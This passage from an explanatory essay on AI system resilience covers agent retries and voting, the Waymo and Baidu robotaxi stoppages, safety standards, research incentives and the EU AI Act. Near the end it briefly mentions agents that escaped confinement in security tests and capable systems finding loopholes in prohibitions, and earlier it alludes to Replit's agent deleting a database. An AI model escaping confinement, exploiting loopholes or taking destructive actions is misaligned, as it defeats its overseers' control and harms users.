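Retries are the simplest remedy, and they work well against brief faults. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, three attempts in a row fail only 0.8% of the time. During an outage, however, all three are likely to fail for the same reason.

A retry can also do harm. Suppose the agent requests a $50 refund and the payment program sends the money, but its reply gets lost. The request times out, the agent tries again, and the customer receives $100. Programmers avoid this by giving each refund a unique number and reusing it for any retry, so that the payment program recognises the second request and ignores it. An operation that is safe to repeat is called idempotent. With an agent, a conventional program should assign the number, because a model that starts over might make up a new one.

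*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), another fault-injection study, states the limit of this method in its title. If an agent cancels a customer's old flight and then can't book the new one, it can safely repeat the cancellation, but the customer still has no flight. Repeating a refund of the wrong amount doesn't correct the amount either.

Such cases call for rollback, a return to an earlier state. In training, engineers can reload a checkpoint because everything that matters is inside the computers, but an agent changes things elsewhere. A database can restore a deleted record, but no program can take back an email that a customer has read, and someone else may have bought the seat before the agent tries to restore the old booking.

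Engineers also have to roll back the agent's record of what it has done. If they restore the database but not the conversation, the model's context will still show that it issued a refund that no longer exists. Rabanser and colleagues list this as an open research problem, since nobody has settled how much of an agent's context and plans a checkpoint should contain.

### Voting among model calls

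Voting is meant to correct errors that the model itself makes. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) propose a system that splits a task into small actions and gives each one to five language models, or to the same model five times. A program groups answers with similar meanings, and the largest group wins if it contains at least 60% of the answers. Otherwise the system requests more answers, up to 13. The researchers work for Lyzr, a company that sells agent software.

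Their calculation is the same as for redundant flight computers, but with more voters. If each call is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, at least three of five calls are wrong 0.116% of the time. With 13 calls, the majority is wrong about once in a million times. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions, which is the Six Sigma standard in manufacturing. As with flight software, confirming such a low rate would take a lot of testing.

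Even if the errors are independent, the stopping rule keeps the error rate on yes-or-no questions from falling below 0.116%, or 1,160 per million. All wrong answers to such a question are the same, so if three of the first five calls are wrong, they make up exactly 60%, and the system accepts their answer without requesting more. The rule works better when there are many possible wrong answers, because three mistaken models may then disagree.

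Independence itself is a much bigger assumption. Patel and colleagues measured how strongly errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that the models always fail together. They found 0.42 for repeated calls to one model, 0.18 when they varied its randomness, and 0.08 for models from different families. For a correlation ρ, a single-call error rate p and an error rate q for voting with independent errors, their formula gives a combined error rate of

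ρp + (1 − ρ)q.

The table applies this formula to 13 calls that are each wrong 5% of the time. The last column assumes that errors at different steps are independent.

| Arrangement | Errors per million actions | Chance that 100 actions all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 50,000 | 0.6% |
| 13 calls, independent errors | about 1 | 99.99% |
| 13 calls, different model families | about 4,000 | 67% |
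| 13 calls, one model with varied randomness | about 9,000 | 40% |
| 13 calls, one model | about 21,000 | 12% |

Patel and colleagues' own formula, with the lowest correlation they measured, gives an error rate more than a thousand times the claimed 3.4 per million. They say the target can still be met with a correlation of up to 0.99, but by this formula the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. Voting still cuts errors roughly twelvefold when the models come from different families, which may well be worth the cost.

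Adding more voters soon stops helping. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the effective number of independent votes among N correlated ones as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

At a correlation of 0.08, 13 votes are worth about 6.6 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 12.5.

Independent evidence also suggests that different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. If that continues, voting will help less as models improve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. The weaker voters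 probably explain some of the gap, but on 98.4% of the questions at least one model chose the right answer, and the vote often went against it.

Voting works better when mistakes lead to different wrong answers. They tend to in long calculations, which can go wrong in many ways, while correct calculations agree. One well-known voting method raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the models share, or supply specialist knowledge that none of them has.

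A faulty tool is this kind of common cause. If the booking program returns the wrong fare, all 13 models read it and may vote unanimously for a wrong answer. Checking the fare against a second source would help more than adding another model. Rabanser and colleagues often found wrong refunds. A conventional program could compare each refund with what the customer paid and block any that was larger.

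## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a large fleet of driverless taxis. An agent that can't reach a booking program can usually wait, but a taxi that waits in an intersection soon gets in someone's way. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo's head of onboard software as saying that physical AI has "no click reboot or reload or refresh".

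### Stopping as a fallback

Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), so one kind of sensor can make up for another's weakness. They also have backup braking, steering and power, and a second computer that can stop the car if the main one fails.

When the car can't continue normally, its fallback is a safe stop. The industry classes Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they must reach that stop without a human driver to take over. Like the red signals on the Swedish railways, this fallback relies on the vehicle being able to wait.

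Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a learned model that proposes the car's path and a separate onboard layer that checks it. Waymo (2026) later described this checking layer as AI-based too. If the two learned from similar data, they may share some blind spots.

In an ambiguous situation, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, whose advice the software can accept or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. A signal typically takes 0.15 seconds to reach an assistant in the United States and 0.25 seconds to reach one abroad, but a car may wait much longer for an assistant to become free.

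### The evening of 20 December

The cars were meant to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the software sometimes also asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The car then waited for an answer.

Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that some lights were dark by noon and that its cars operated without notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and the answers began to arrive late. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

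Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which California defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car can't proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo said that congestion and other drivers' behaviour may have caused some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it probably counted stops instead of cars.

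*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold about ten minutes later. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven incidents, in one case for 41 minutes.

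These records probably leave out many incidents because city staff put emergency work before paperwork. SFMTA also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

### How one safe stop becomes a blocked city

A modest rise in requests can cause long waits. Suppose ten assistants can each answer one request a minute. At eight requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly, but at 15 the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to join the queue will wait about 15 minutes.

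Waiting cars also slow the traffic around them, which can stop more cars. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote assistants deal with each car separately. Most of the city's incident reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had suspended the service by then, but the cars still had to park or return to their depots.

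The average availability of each car doesn't show this danger, because it can be the same whether cars get stuck separately or together. Suppose each of 800 cars is available 99.9% of the time and spends the other 0.1%, about nine hours a year, waiting for help. If the waits are independent, on average fewer than one car is waiting at any moment, and there are almost never more than five. If all the cars wait during the same nine hours, all 800 are stuck at once.

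The power cut was a common cause of several problems, like the failure of a power supply shared by several flight computers. It put out traffic lights, and the dark lights prompted the requests. It also cut power at some of Waymo's own facilities, so the company began calling cars back at about 3 p.m. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks failed as well. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, so it is unclear whether poor connections also contributed.

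The telephone line that was supposed to help emergency crews also became overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city received about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day.

Waymo had received a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same line five times over several hours and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. As with the 737 MAX, working under demanding conditions did not ensure that the company would protect a function others depended on.

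### Was the driving model to blame?

The published evidence suggests that the rule about waiting contributed more to the long stops than the learned driving model did. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 long stops had happened at those signals, fewer than a quarter of the crossings would have involved one. Neither Waymo's account nor the city's shows that the cars misread the dark lights the way laboratory robots misjudged a scene after someone turned the camera slightly.

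Waymo chose the confirmation rule and how many assistants to employ. It says it introduced the rule out of caution early in its deployment, and that the rule worked in smaller outages. By December 2025, its fleet was much larger, and the cars could all request confirmation at once. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, calling the event an "operational management failure".

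This doesn't rule out a fault in the learned parts of the system. The cars sent requests for help when their software had low confidence, and Waymo's accounts don't explain how the software measures confidence. If a learned component often produced low confidence scores at intersections that were easy to cross, it helped to cause the backlog.

Most of Waymo's remedies change the system around the driving model. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, and a Waymo director told city leaders that cars in such an area needn't ask for confirmation at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo presumably thinks its driving model can handle dark intersections, or it wouldn't have made this change. But if a car misjudges one, no remote assistant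 will correct it, so Waymo has given up some protection for individual cars to avoid a traffic jam.

The company also promised to keep a line open for large emergencies and gave the people who answer it more training. At the hearing, it would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to guarantee faster responses.

A time limit on waiting for a remote assistant could also help. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe even if no remote assistant answers. A truck would then make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. City streets have fewer places to pull over, but a car with a time limit could start looking for one before a long queue forms behind it.

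The remedy for blackouts does not cover other disruptions. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio park, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power, and tow trucks had to remove them.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. A traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said at least 100 cars were affected.

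Stopping was a worse fallback in Wuhan, where some of Baidu's robotaxis stood in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic. The police reported no injuries. According to Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the cars from behind.

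In San Francisco, the power cut produced more requests than the staff could answer, and most cars eventually drove on. In Wuhan, the police blamed a "system failure" and reported no comparable outside event, though they were still investigating the cause on 1 April. A hundred cars are unlikely to break down independently on the same evening, so something they shared probably failed, such as a server, a network connection or a piece of software. If the cars needed a central service to keep moving, that service was a single point of failure, which backup brakes and extra sensors could not remove.

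### What crash records measure

Waymo's cars seem to do well in ordinary traffic. The company says they have fewer crashes that cause injury and fewer that set off an airbag than human drivers, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company magazine investigation. By August 2026 the cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver.

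That distance is enough to compare common kinds of crashes, but not deaths. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect about 2.4 deaths in 200 million miles of average human driving. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would still have about a 9% chance of no deaths over that distance. Comparisons also have to allow for where the cars drive, since a mile on a city street carries different risks from a mile on a rural highway.

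Crash records also miss most of what went wrong on 20 December. A car that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything doesn't appear in them. Detailed records of stops would show such failures, but companies can ask California's regulator to keep the records they submit confidential. Waymo asked for this, though it voluntarily released its totals for the outage. San Francisco wants the number, length and location of all such stops made public.

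### What the road standards ask

Three international documents cover most of the relevant engineering. One of them, ISO 26262, deals with hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a dead sensor or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The worst combinations require the strictest development and testing. At that level, the usual target is less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit for flight control computers. Hazards in a driverless car get higher ratings because there is no driver to control them.

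ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera that is working as designed. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones they don't yet know about, and reduce the risk to an acceptable level. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI components. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for a learned component, justify their choice of training data, test the result and monitor it in use.

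The San Francisco stoppage fits ISO 21448 best, because the cars' hardware worked and the waiting rule worked as Waymo had designed it. But these documents are mainly about the safety of a vehicle and its components. An engineer who analyses one car at one dark intersection may reasonably conclude that waiting is safest. The engineer would see the danger only by including the number of cars, the number of assistants and the ambulance behind the cars.

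San Francisco has asked the state to fill this gap by requiring robotaxi companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, consult the city about them and test them in joint exercises. Waymo told the commission that the outage had raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand some proof that the companies can cope with an earthquake.

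## Does the research environment explain the neglect of resilience?

In several of these cases, a known and affordable protection existed before the failure. A database account without the right to delete would have stopped Replit's agent, and a simple check on where requests went would have exposed Anthropic's routing bug. One explanation for why nobody had added such protections blames the conditions under which people do AI research. The argument has five steps:

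1. Researchers can stop and restart their work, and they watch it while it runs.
2. They rank papers and models by average score on clean tests.
3. Resilience costs computing and effort without raising those scores.
4. Designs without spare capacity therefore win.
5. Those designs go into products with little redesign.

Under this argument, researchers could produce brittle systems without wanting to, just as a plant breeder who selects only for yield in well-watered fields may end up with a crop that can't survive a drought.

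### Work that can stop and start again

AI researchers can restart most of their work, as Meta's engineers did by hand at least 35 times while training OPT-175B, but so can most other programmers. In *Beyond efficiency*, Ackley (2013) traces the habit of ignoring faults to the first digital computers. Engineers made the hardware reliable, so programmers could assume that every instruction worked. The machines were slow and expensive, so programs had to be efficient, and paid staff watched the programs run. Ackley calls the resulting attitude "CEO", for "Correctness and Efficiency Only", and says teachers still pass it on to students.

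If he is right, AI researchers inherited the attitude from the rest of computing. Restarts and supervision may then help explain why people leave software of all kinds unprotected, but they can't explain why learned systems would be more brittle than other programs written under the same conditions.

### What researchers reward

For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every property it presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. Robustness was not among the six most common values.

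These statements are good evidence of what researchers think will be rewarded, because authors write conference papers to persuade reviewers, but they are weaker evidence that researchers neglect robustness. Generalization, which means working well on new data, overlaps with robustness, and *Research Borderlands* (2025), a study of how research cultures write, groups the two together. Its list of ten values comes from *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) and has no separate category for reliability, so a count based on it can't show how many authors care whether their system survives a fault. The conference papers also predate today's language models.

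Tests of reliability have become more common since then. LIBERO-Plus moves a robot's camera, ReliabilityBench breaks an agent's tools, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on every task. Such tests can reveal differences in reliability that an average score hides. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, while another has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 80%. If a task counts only when the agent solves it all five times, the first agent still scores 80%, but the second scores about 33% (0.8⁵).

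Pan and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring and mention a draft method from the US standards institute NIST for designing evaluations around a particular use. But in 2026 they wrote that benchmarks reporting rare and severe failures, instead of averages, still had to be developed. Researchers can now measure reliability, but a developer can still publish a high average score without measuring it.

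### Sorting cards with a faulty comparison

A small experiment by Ackley shows how a test on working equipment can hide a method's resilience. He compared three ways of sorting a shuffled deck of 52 cards, all of which compare two cards at a time:

- Quick sort picks a card, puts the lower cards in one pile and the higher ones in another, and then sorts each pile in the same way.
- Merge sort sorts two halves of the deck separately, then combines them by repeatedly taking the lower of the two top cards.
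- Bubble sort goes through the deck again and again, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. It is so slow on long lists that computer scientists like to make fun of it.

Ackley then made the comparison give a random answer 10% of the time. He scored each result by adding up how far every card was from its correct place. A correctly sorted deck scores 0, a randomly shuffled deck averages about 901, and a reversed deck scores 1,352.

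Bubble sort did far better than the other two. Beechly (2025) repeated the test in a hobby project, *tensort*, and reports average scores of 4 for bubble sort, 201 for merge sort and 202 for quick sort, where lower is better. When quick sort puts a card in the wrong pile, it never compares that card with the other pile again. Bubble sort moves a card only one place at a time, and later passes often correct a wrong move.

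When every comparison is accurate, all three methods sort the deck correctly. A contest judged on correctness and speed would therefore rank bubble sort last, and the judges would never learn what it is good at. According to the argument, the same thing happens to resilient designs in AI research.

However, Ackley also found that quick sort and merge sort became competitive with bubble sort when he repeated every comparison six times and used the most common answer. Merge sort needs at most 249 comparisons for 52 cards, so the repeated version needs up to 1,494, compared with 1,326 for a plain bubble sort. If faults are independent, a designer can start with an efficient method, add redundancy later, and use about as much computation in total as a method that was robust from the start.

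Related faults are harder to fix this way. In another test, the comparison also repeated its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort scored nearly 90, quick sort over 550 and merge sort over 650. Six repetitions still left both efficient methods above 250. Merge sort scored 747 in Beechly's version of this test, not much better than leaving the deck shuffled.

Inefficiency doesn't guarantee robustness either. *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms* (Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári, 2009) tested six sorting methods with comparisons that sometimes went wrong, most often between nearly equal values. Bubble sort was again the most robust, but another slow method, insertion sort, was inaccurate because one mistake led to others. Merge sort was almost as robust as bubble sort and needed far fewer comparisons.

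A little redundancy of the right kind can also greatly reduce error. Beechly designed a method that splits a list into groups of three and checks the order of each group in several ways. On 2,048 items, one version took 17 times as long as merge sort but had about a hundredth of the error. Bubble sort had even less error but took over a minute, while Beechly's method took a twentieth of a second.

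### What a backup costs

Backups for learned systems also have measurable drawbacks. In *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge*, Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues studied models that run on small computers near their users instead of in large data centres. They write that research on such systems has mostly focused on speed and efficiency and done little on resilience, although the devices often lose power or their network connection.

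In one experiment, five small computers on a Wi-Fi network sent a "heartbeat" signal to a controller every 0.05 seconds. A missing heartbeat could mean a failed computer or a poor connection, so the controller waited before declaring a failure. Detection took 1.5 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 21 metres. Switching to a backup that was already loaded then took 0.003 seconds.

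Loading a model from disk took only 0.17 seconds on average, so keeping a backup loaded shortened the typical outage by only about a tenth, while constantly taking up scarce memory. Detecting failures faster would have helped much more. The backup also had to share a computer with another model. After the switch, the backup ran 17.2% slower than the original had, and the other model ran 9.8% slower. Using a smaller model as the backup avoided the first slowdown but not the second, and smaller models are usually less accurate.

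Other protections have much smaller drawbacks. ByteDance's AEGIS slowed training by less than 1%, and adversarial training slightly improved accuracy on unaltered handwritten digits. The lack of reward probably discourages researchers more than these drawbacks do. A researcher has little reason to spend even a week on a protection that won't change the paper's results.

### Equal scores, different models

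Choosing the model with the highest score doesn't necessarily favour brittle models. Suppose one network recognises cows mainly by their shape and another mainly by the grass around them. If every cow in the training and test pictures stands on grass, both networks get the same score. Testing both on pictures of cows on a beach would reveal the difference.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on far more pictures, and ran the last stage of its training 30 times. They tested all the copies on ordinary pictures and on heavily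 distorted ones. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, followed by the standard deviation across copies in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

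If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 ResNet-50 copies would be about 11 points apart on pixelated pictures, but only half a point apart on unaltered ones. A copy's score on unaltered pictures barely predicted its score on distorted ones, so for these distortions, picking the top scorer on unaltered pictures is close to picking at random.

In other cases, brittleness does raise scores on the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer network that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were a good clue in the test pictures, so a network that ignored them would probably have scored lower. But a patient who hasn't seen a doctor has no such marks. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs can raise test scores in the same way.

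Picking an unlucky copy explains only a small part of the damage. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated pictures, and the luckiest of 50 copies would probably have lost about five fewer. All the copies shared the rest of the loss, so a developer would have to change the design, the data or the training to reduce it.

The variation matters in practice too. D'Amour and colleagues made ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease. The copies performed similarly on images from the types of camera used in training, but differed more on images from an unfamiliar type. A clinic with that camera would get a better or worse tool by chance, and could not tell which from the usual test. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for whatever behaviour a use requires, and say that training a model to behave that way need not lower its score on the usual test. If so,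 developers have missed out on some robustness simply because nobody checked for it.

### From prototype to product

A brittle prototype does little harm if engineers rebuild it before anyone depends on it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned from experience at Google that developers can build useful learning systems quickly but often face very large maintenance costs. They call these costs technical debt, a programmers' term for the extra work that shortcuts create later.

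"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" says that as little as 5% of the code in a mature system may do machine learning, while the rest moves data in and out of it. The paper partly blames this extra code on the separation of research from engineering, because engineers may receive a finished package that they don't fully understand. It also describes a significant danger that time pressure will push a prototype into service.

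Sculley and colleagues summed up another difficulty as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose one model in a system always estimates delivery times ten minutes too low, and a second model has learned to add the ten minutes back. If an engineer corrects the first model, the second still adds ten minutes, so the system becomes less accurate. Late repairs to a learned system are therefore riskier than they look.

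This evidence comes from the accounts of experienced engineers rather than a count of how many prototypes reach users unchanged. The 95% figure also shows that companies do a great deal of engineering around a model, even when they deploy the researchers' model unchanged. Waymo, for example, added backup brakes, steering and computers to its cars. The problem also affects systems that don't use machine learning. Sculley and colleagues' most dramatic example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of old experimental code that nobody had removed.

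Fault injection could reveal such weaknesses before release. In *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) found 160 papers and code repositories from 2001 to 2024 on how AI systems fail and how to imitate those failures. So researchers have studied the subject, but the survey concludes that the people who build fault-injection tools pay too little attention to records of real failures.

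The survey lists deployment mistakes among the real faults in the service that users see, such as installing an outdated model, setting a wrong file path or allocating too little computing power. By its account, the tools imitate bad data, failed calls between programs, network trouble and attacks at that level, but not deployment mistakes. Anthropic's routing bug and wrong server setting were much closer to deployment mistakes than to the faults the tools imitate. A company could therefore run every standard test and still be unprepared for the faults it is most likely to cause itself.

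### What a decade of attention achieved

Lack of credit is probably not the only reason resilience is scarce, because resilience has not improved quickly where researchers do get credit for it. Work on worst-case changes to images has earned them credit for more than ten years. Adversarial examples became a large research field with its own benchmarks and competing defences, but nobody has found a general solution. In Go, three separate defences failed against newly trained attackers, although the defenders knew exactly which weakness they had to remove.

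On present evidence, worst-case robustness is mainly a hard technical problem, and different working conditions might have produced more attempts without producing a solution. Someone who blames research conditions could reply that the effort was still small, as it was in KataGo's case, but no one has shown that a much larger effort solves the problem.

### Who pays for the fault

Large training runs are a good test of the argument because they have all the conditions that supposedly lead to neglect. Engineers watch the run, they can restart it from a checkpoint, and no customer is waiting for the next step. We would therefore expect little protection against faults. Yet by 2024, software handled nearly all interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, and ByteDance later built systems that find single defective chips among thousands.

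The likely reason is that an idle or miscalculating cluster costs the developer a lot of money, and the developer could have prevented the failure. Ackley writes that in ordinary software, failures caused by faults are "billed to someone else". Similarly, when a robotaxi blocks a fire engine, much of the harm falls on people who have no contract with its owner.

This explanation also has gaps. Anthropic had no check on where requests went, although one would have cost very little and protected paying customers. The habit of judging a system by its benchmark scores seems to have delayed that check. People also can't weigh the cost of faults they don't know about, and few companies measure how often their models fail silently.

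### When hardening can wait

Most prototypes never reach a user, so protecting all of them would waste effort. Sculley and colleagues themselves say that there are often sound strategic reasons to take on technical debt. Suppose protecting a prototype costs e weeks of work if engineers do it early and l weeks if they do it after the prototype has been chosen for release. If a share s of prototypes is released, early protection saves work only when

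e < s × l.

If early protection takes two weeks per prototype, late protection takes 20 weeks, and one prototype in 20 is released, early protection takes 40 weeks of work per released product, so waiting is better. If one prototype in five is released, early protection takes ten weeks per released product and becomes the better choice.

The calculation assumes that somebody will eventually do the postponed work, which time pressure often prevents, and that the work can still be done late. Engineers can add a permission limit or a checksum to a finished system, but McCourt and colleagues' models learned to tolerate faults during training. A developer who wanted that tolerance in an existing model would have to train it further or start again. Research conditions probably do the most harm to protections that are learned in training, because a choice made for convenience in the laboratory is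 then hard to reverse.

### Will better models be more reliable?

A developer may also reasonably hope that the next model will solve the problem without special effort. D'Amour and colleagues found some support for this. On pixelated pictures, ResNet-50 kept 26% of its normal accuracy, while the larger and more thoroughly trained BiT kept 64%. But copies of BiT still differed from each other 19 times as much on pictures with altered contrast as on unaltered ones. For AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

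People also give better systems harder jobs. If errors are independent, cutting an agent's error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step raises the share of 100-step tasks it completes from 37% to 90%. If its owner then gives it 1,000-step tasks, the share drops back to 37%, and each failure wastes more work.

### Can engineers write a specification for AI?

If research habits are part of the problem, AI developers could copy the habits of fields that build dependable machines. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued for this in 2021 and 2022. He said that people who worry about AI catastrophes reject safety practices from other fields, and he called this one of the dumbest mistakes ever made by very smart people. His main proposal was a detailed specification, hundreds of pages long, describing how the system should behave and how much error is acceptable in each area of use.

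Steven Byrnes disagrees. He works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever capable people can do, and previously spent about five years as a physicist at an engineering firm. His colleagues there built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says such engineers know exactly what a device should do and what conditions it will meet, and can calculate its performance from the properties of its parts. They compare test measurements with those calculations, and a surprising measurement shows that they have misunderstood something, even if the device passed.

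Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI. His example is an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994, nobody could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things its makers had not thought of.

Byrnes argues that if developers instead specified only what the system must not do, a capable system would find loopholes in any list of precise prohibitions, however long. A general rule, such as obeying the spirit of the law, can be stated briefly, but nobody knows how to make a system follow it reliably.

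Another possible answer is to improve the system gradually through trial and error, as AI companies do now. Byrnes thinks this will fail because a world full of AGIs would differ too much from any safe test. He compares this to fearing that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth of the size, and then one a fifth of the size, would not make the full-sized test safe.

Byrnes still calls the old practices the bare minimum for anything that has to work the first time, and he blames AI companies for racing to build a system that nobody knows how to apply them to. He thinks a usable specification would have to describe the system's motives instead of its actions, but he admits he doesn't know how to write or test one.

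The two positions are easier to reconcile for present systems than for AGI. A company can specify that a refund must not exceed the original payment, even though nobody can fully specify good advice. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Separate software would enforce the limits so the agent couldn't waive them.

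They also think much of reliability engineering carries over if its terms are redefined for AI. Instead of heating a part until it breaks, a tester might feed a model corrupted or hostile inputs. Retraining the model or tightening a permission would count as a repair. Any change to the model, its instructions or its tools would require retesting whatever it affected.

This seems the most practical approach for now, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, because a limit only blocks actions that somebody thought to forbid. Pan and colleagues themselves point to security tests in which agents escaped confinement and affected real systems. Achiam's proposal is therefore most useful for narrow tasks with clear limits, and least useful for the open-ended work that companies most want AI to do.

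### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

A law can make developers pay attention to faults that mainly hurt other people. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in certain products. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime.

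The article requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether inside the system or in its surroundings. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to do this. Developers must also protect their systems against attackers, including those who use adversarial examples or tamper with training data. If a system keeps learning in use, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort what it learns next.

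Article 15 sets no failure rate comparable to aviation's one in a billion flight hours. Companies have to work out what is "appropriate" with the help of technical standards, which fell behind schedule. The requirements for most high-risk uses were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

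Article 15 will also leave out many of the systems discussed so far. A general chatbot counts as high-risk only when somebody uses it for one of the listed purposes. Cars and aircraft come under separate EU laws, so the article doesn't apply to them directly. The Act also exempts research and development that takes place before a system goes on the market. Researchers can therefore keep their restarts and clean tests, and companies will have to add the missing resilience before they sell the product. Companies can add protections such as backups and permission limits at that point, but they would have to start preparing during the exempt stage for any tolerance that a model can only acquire in training.
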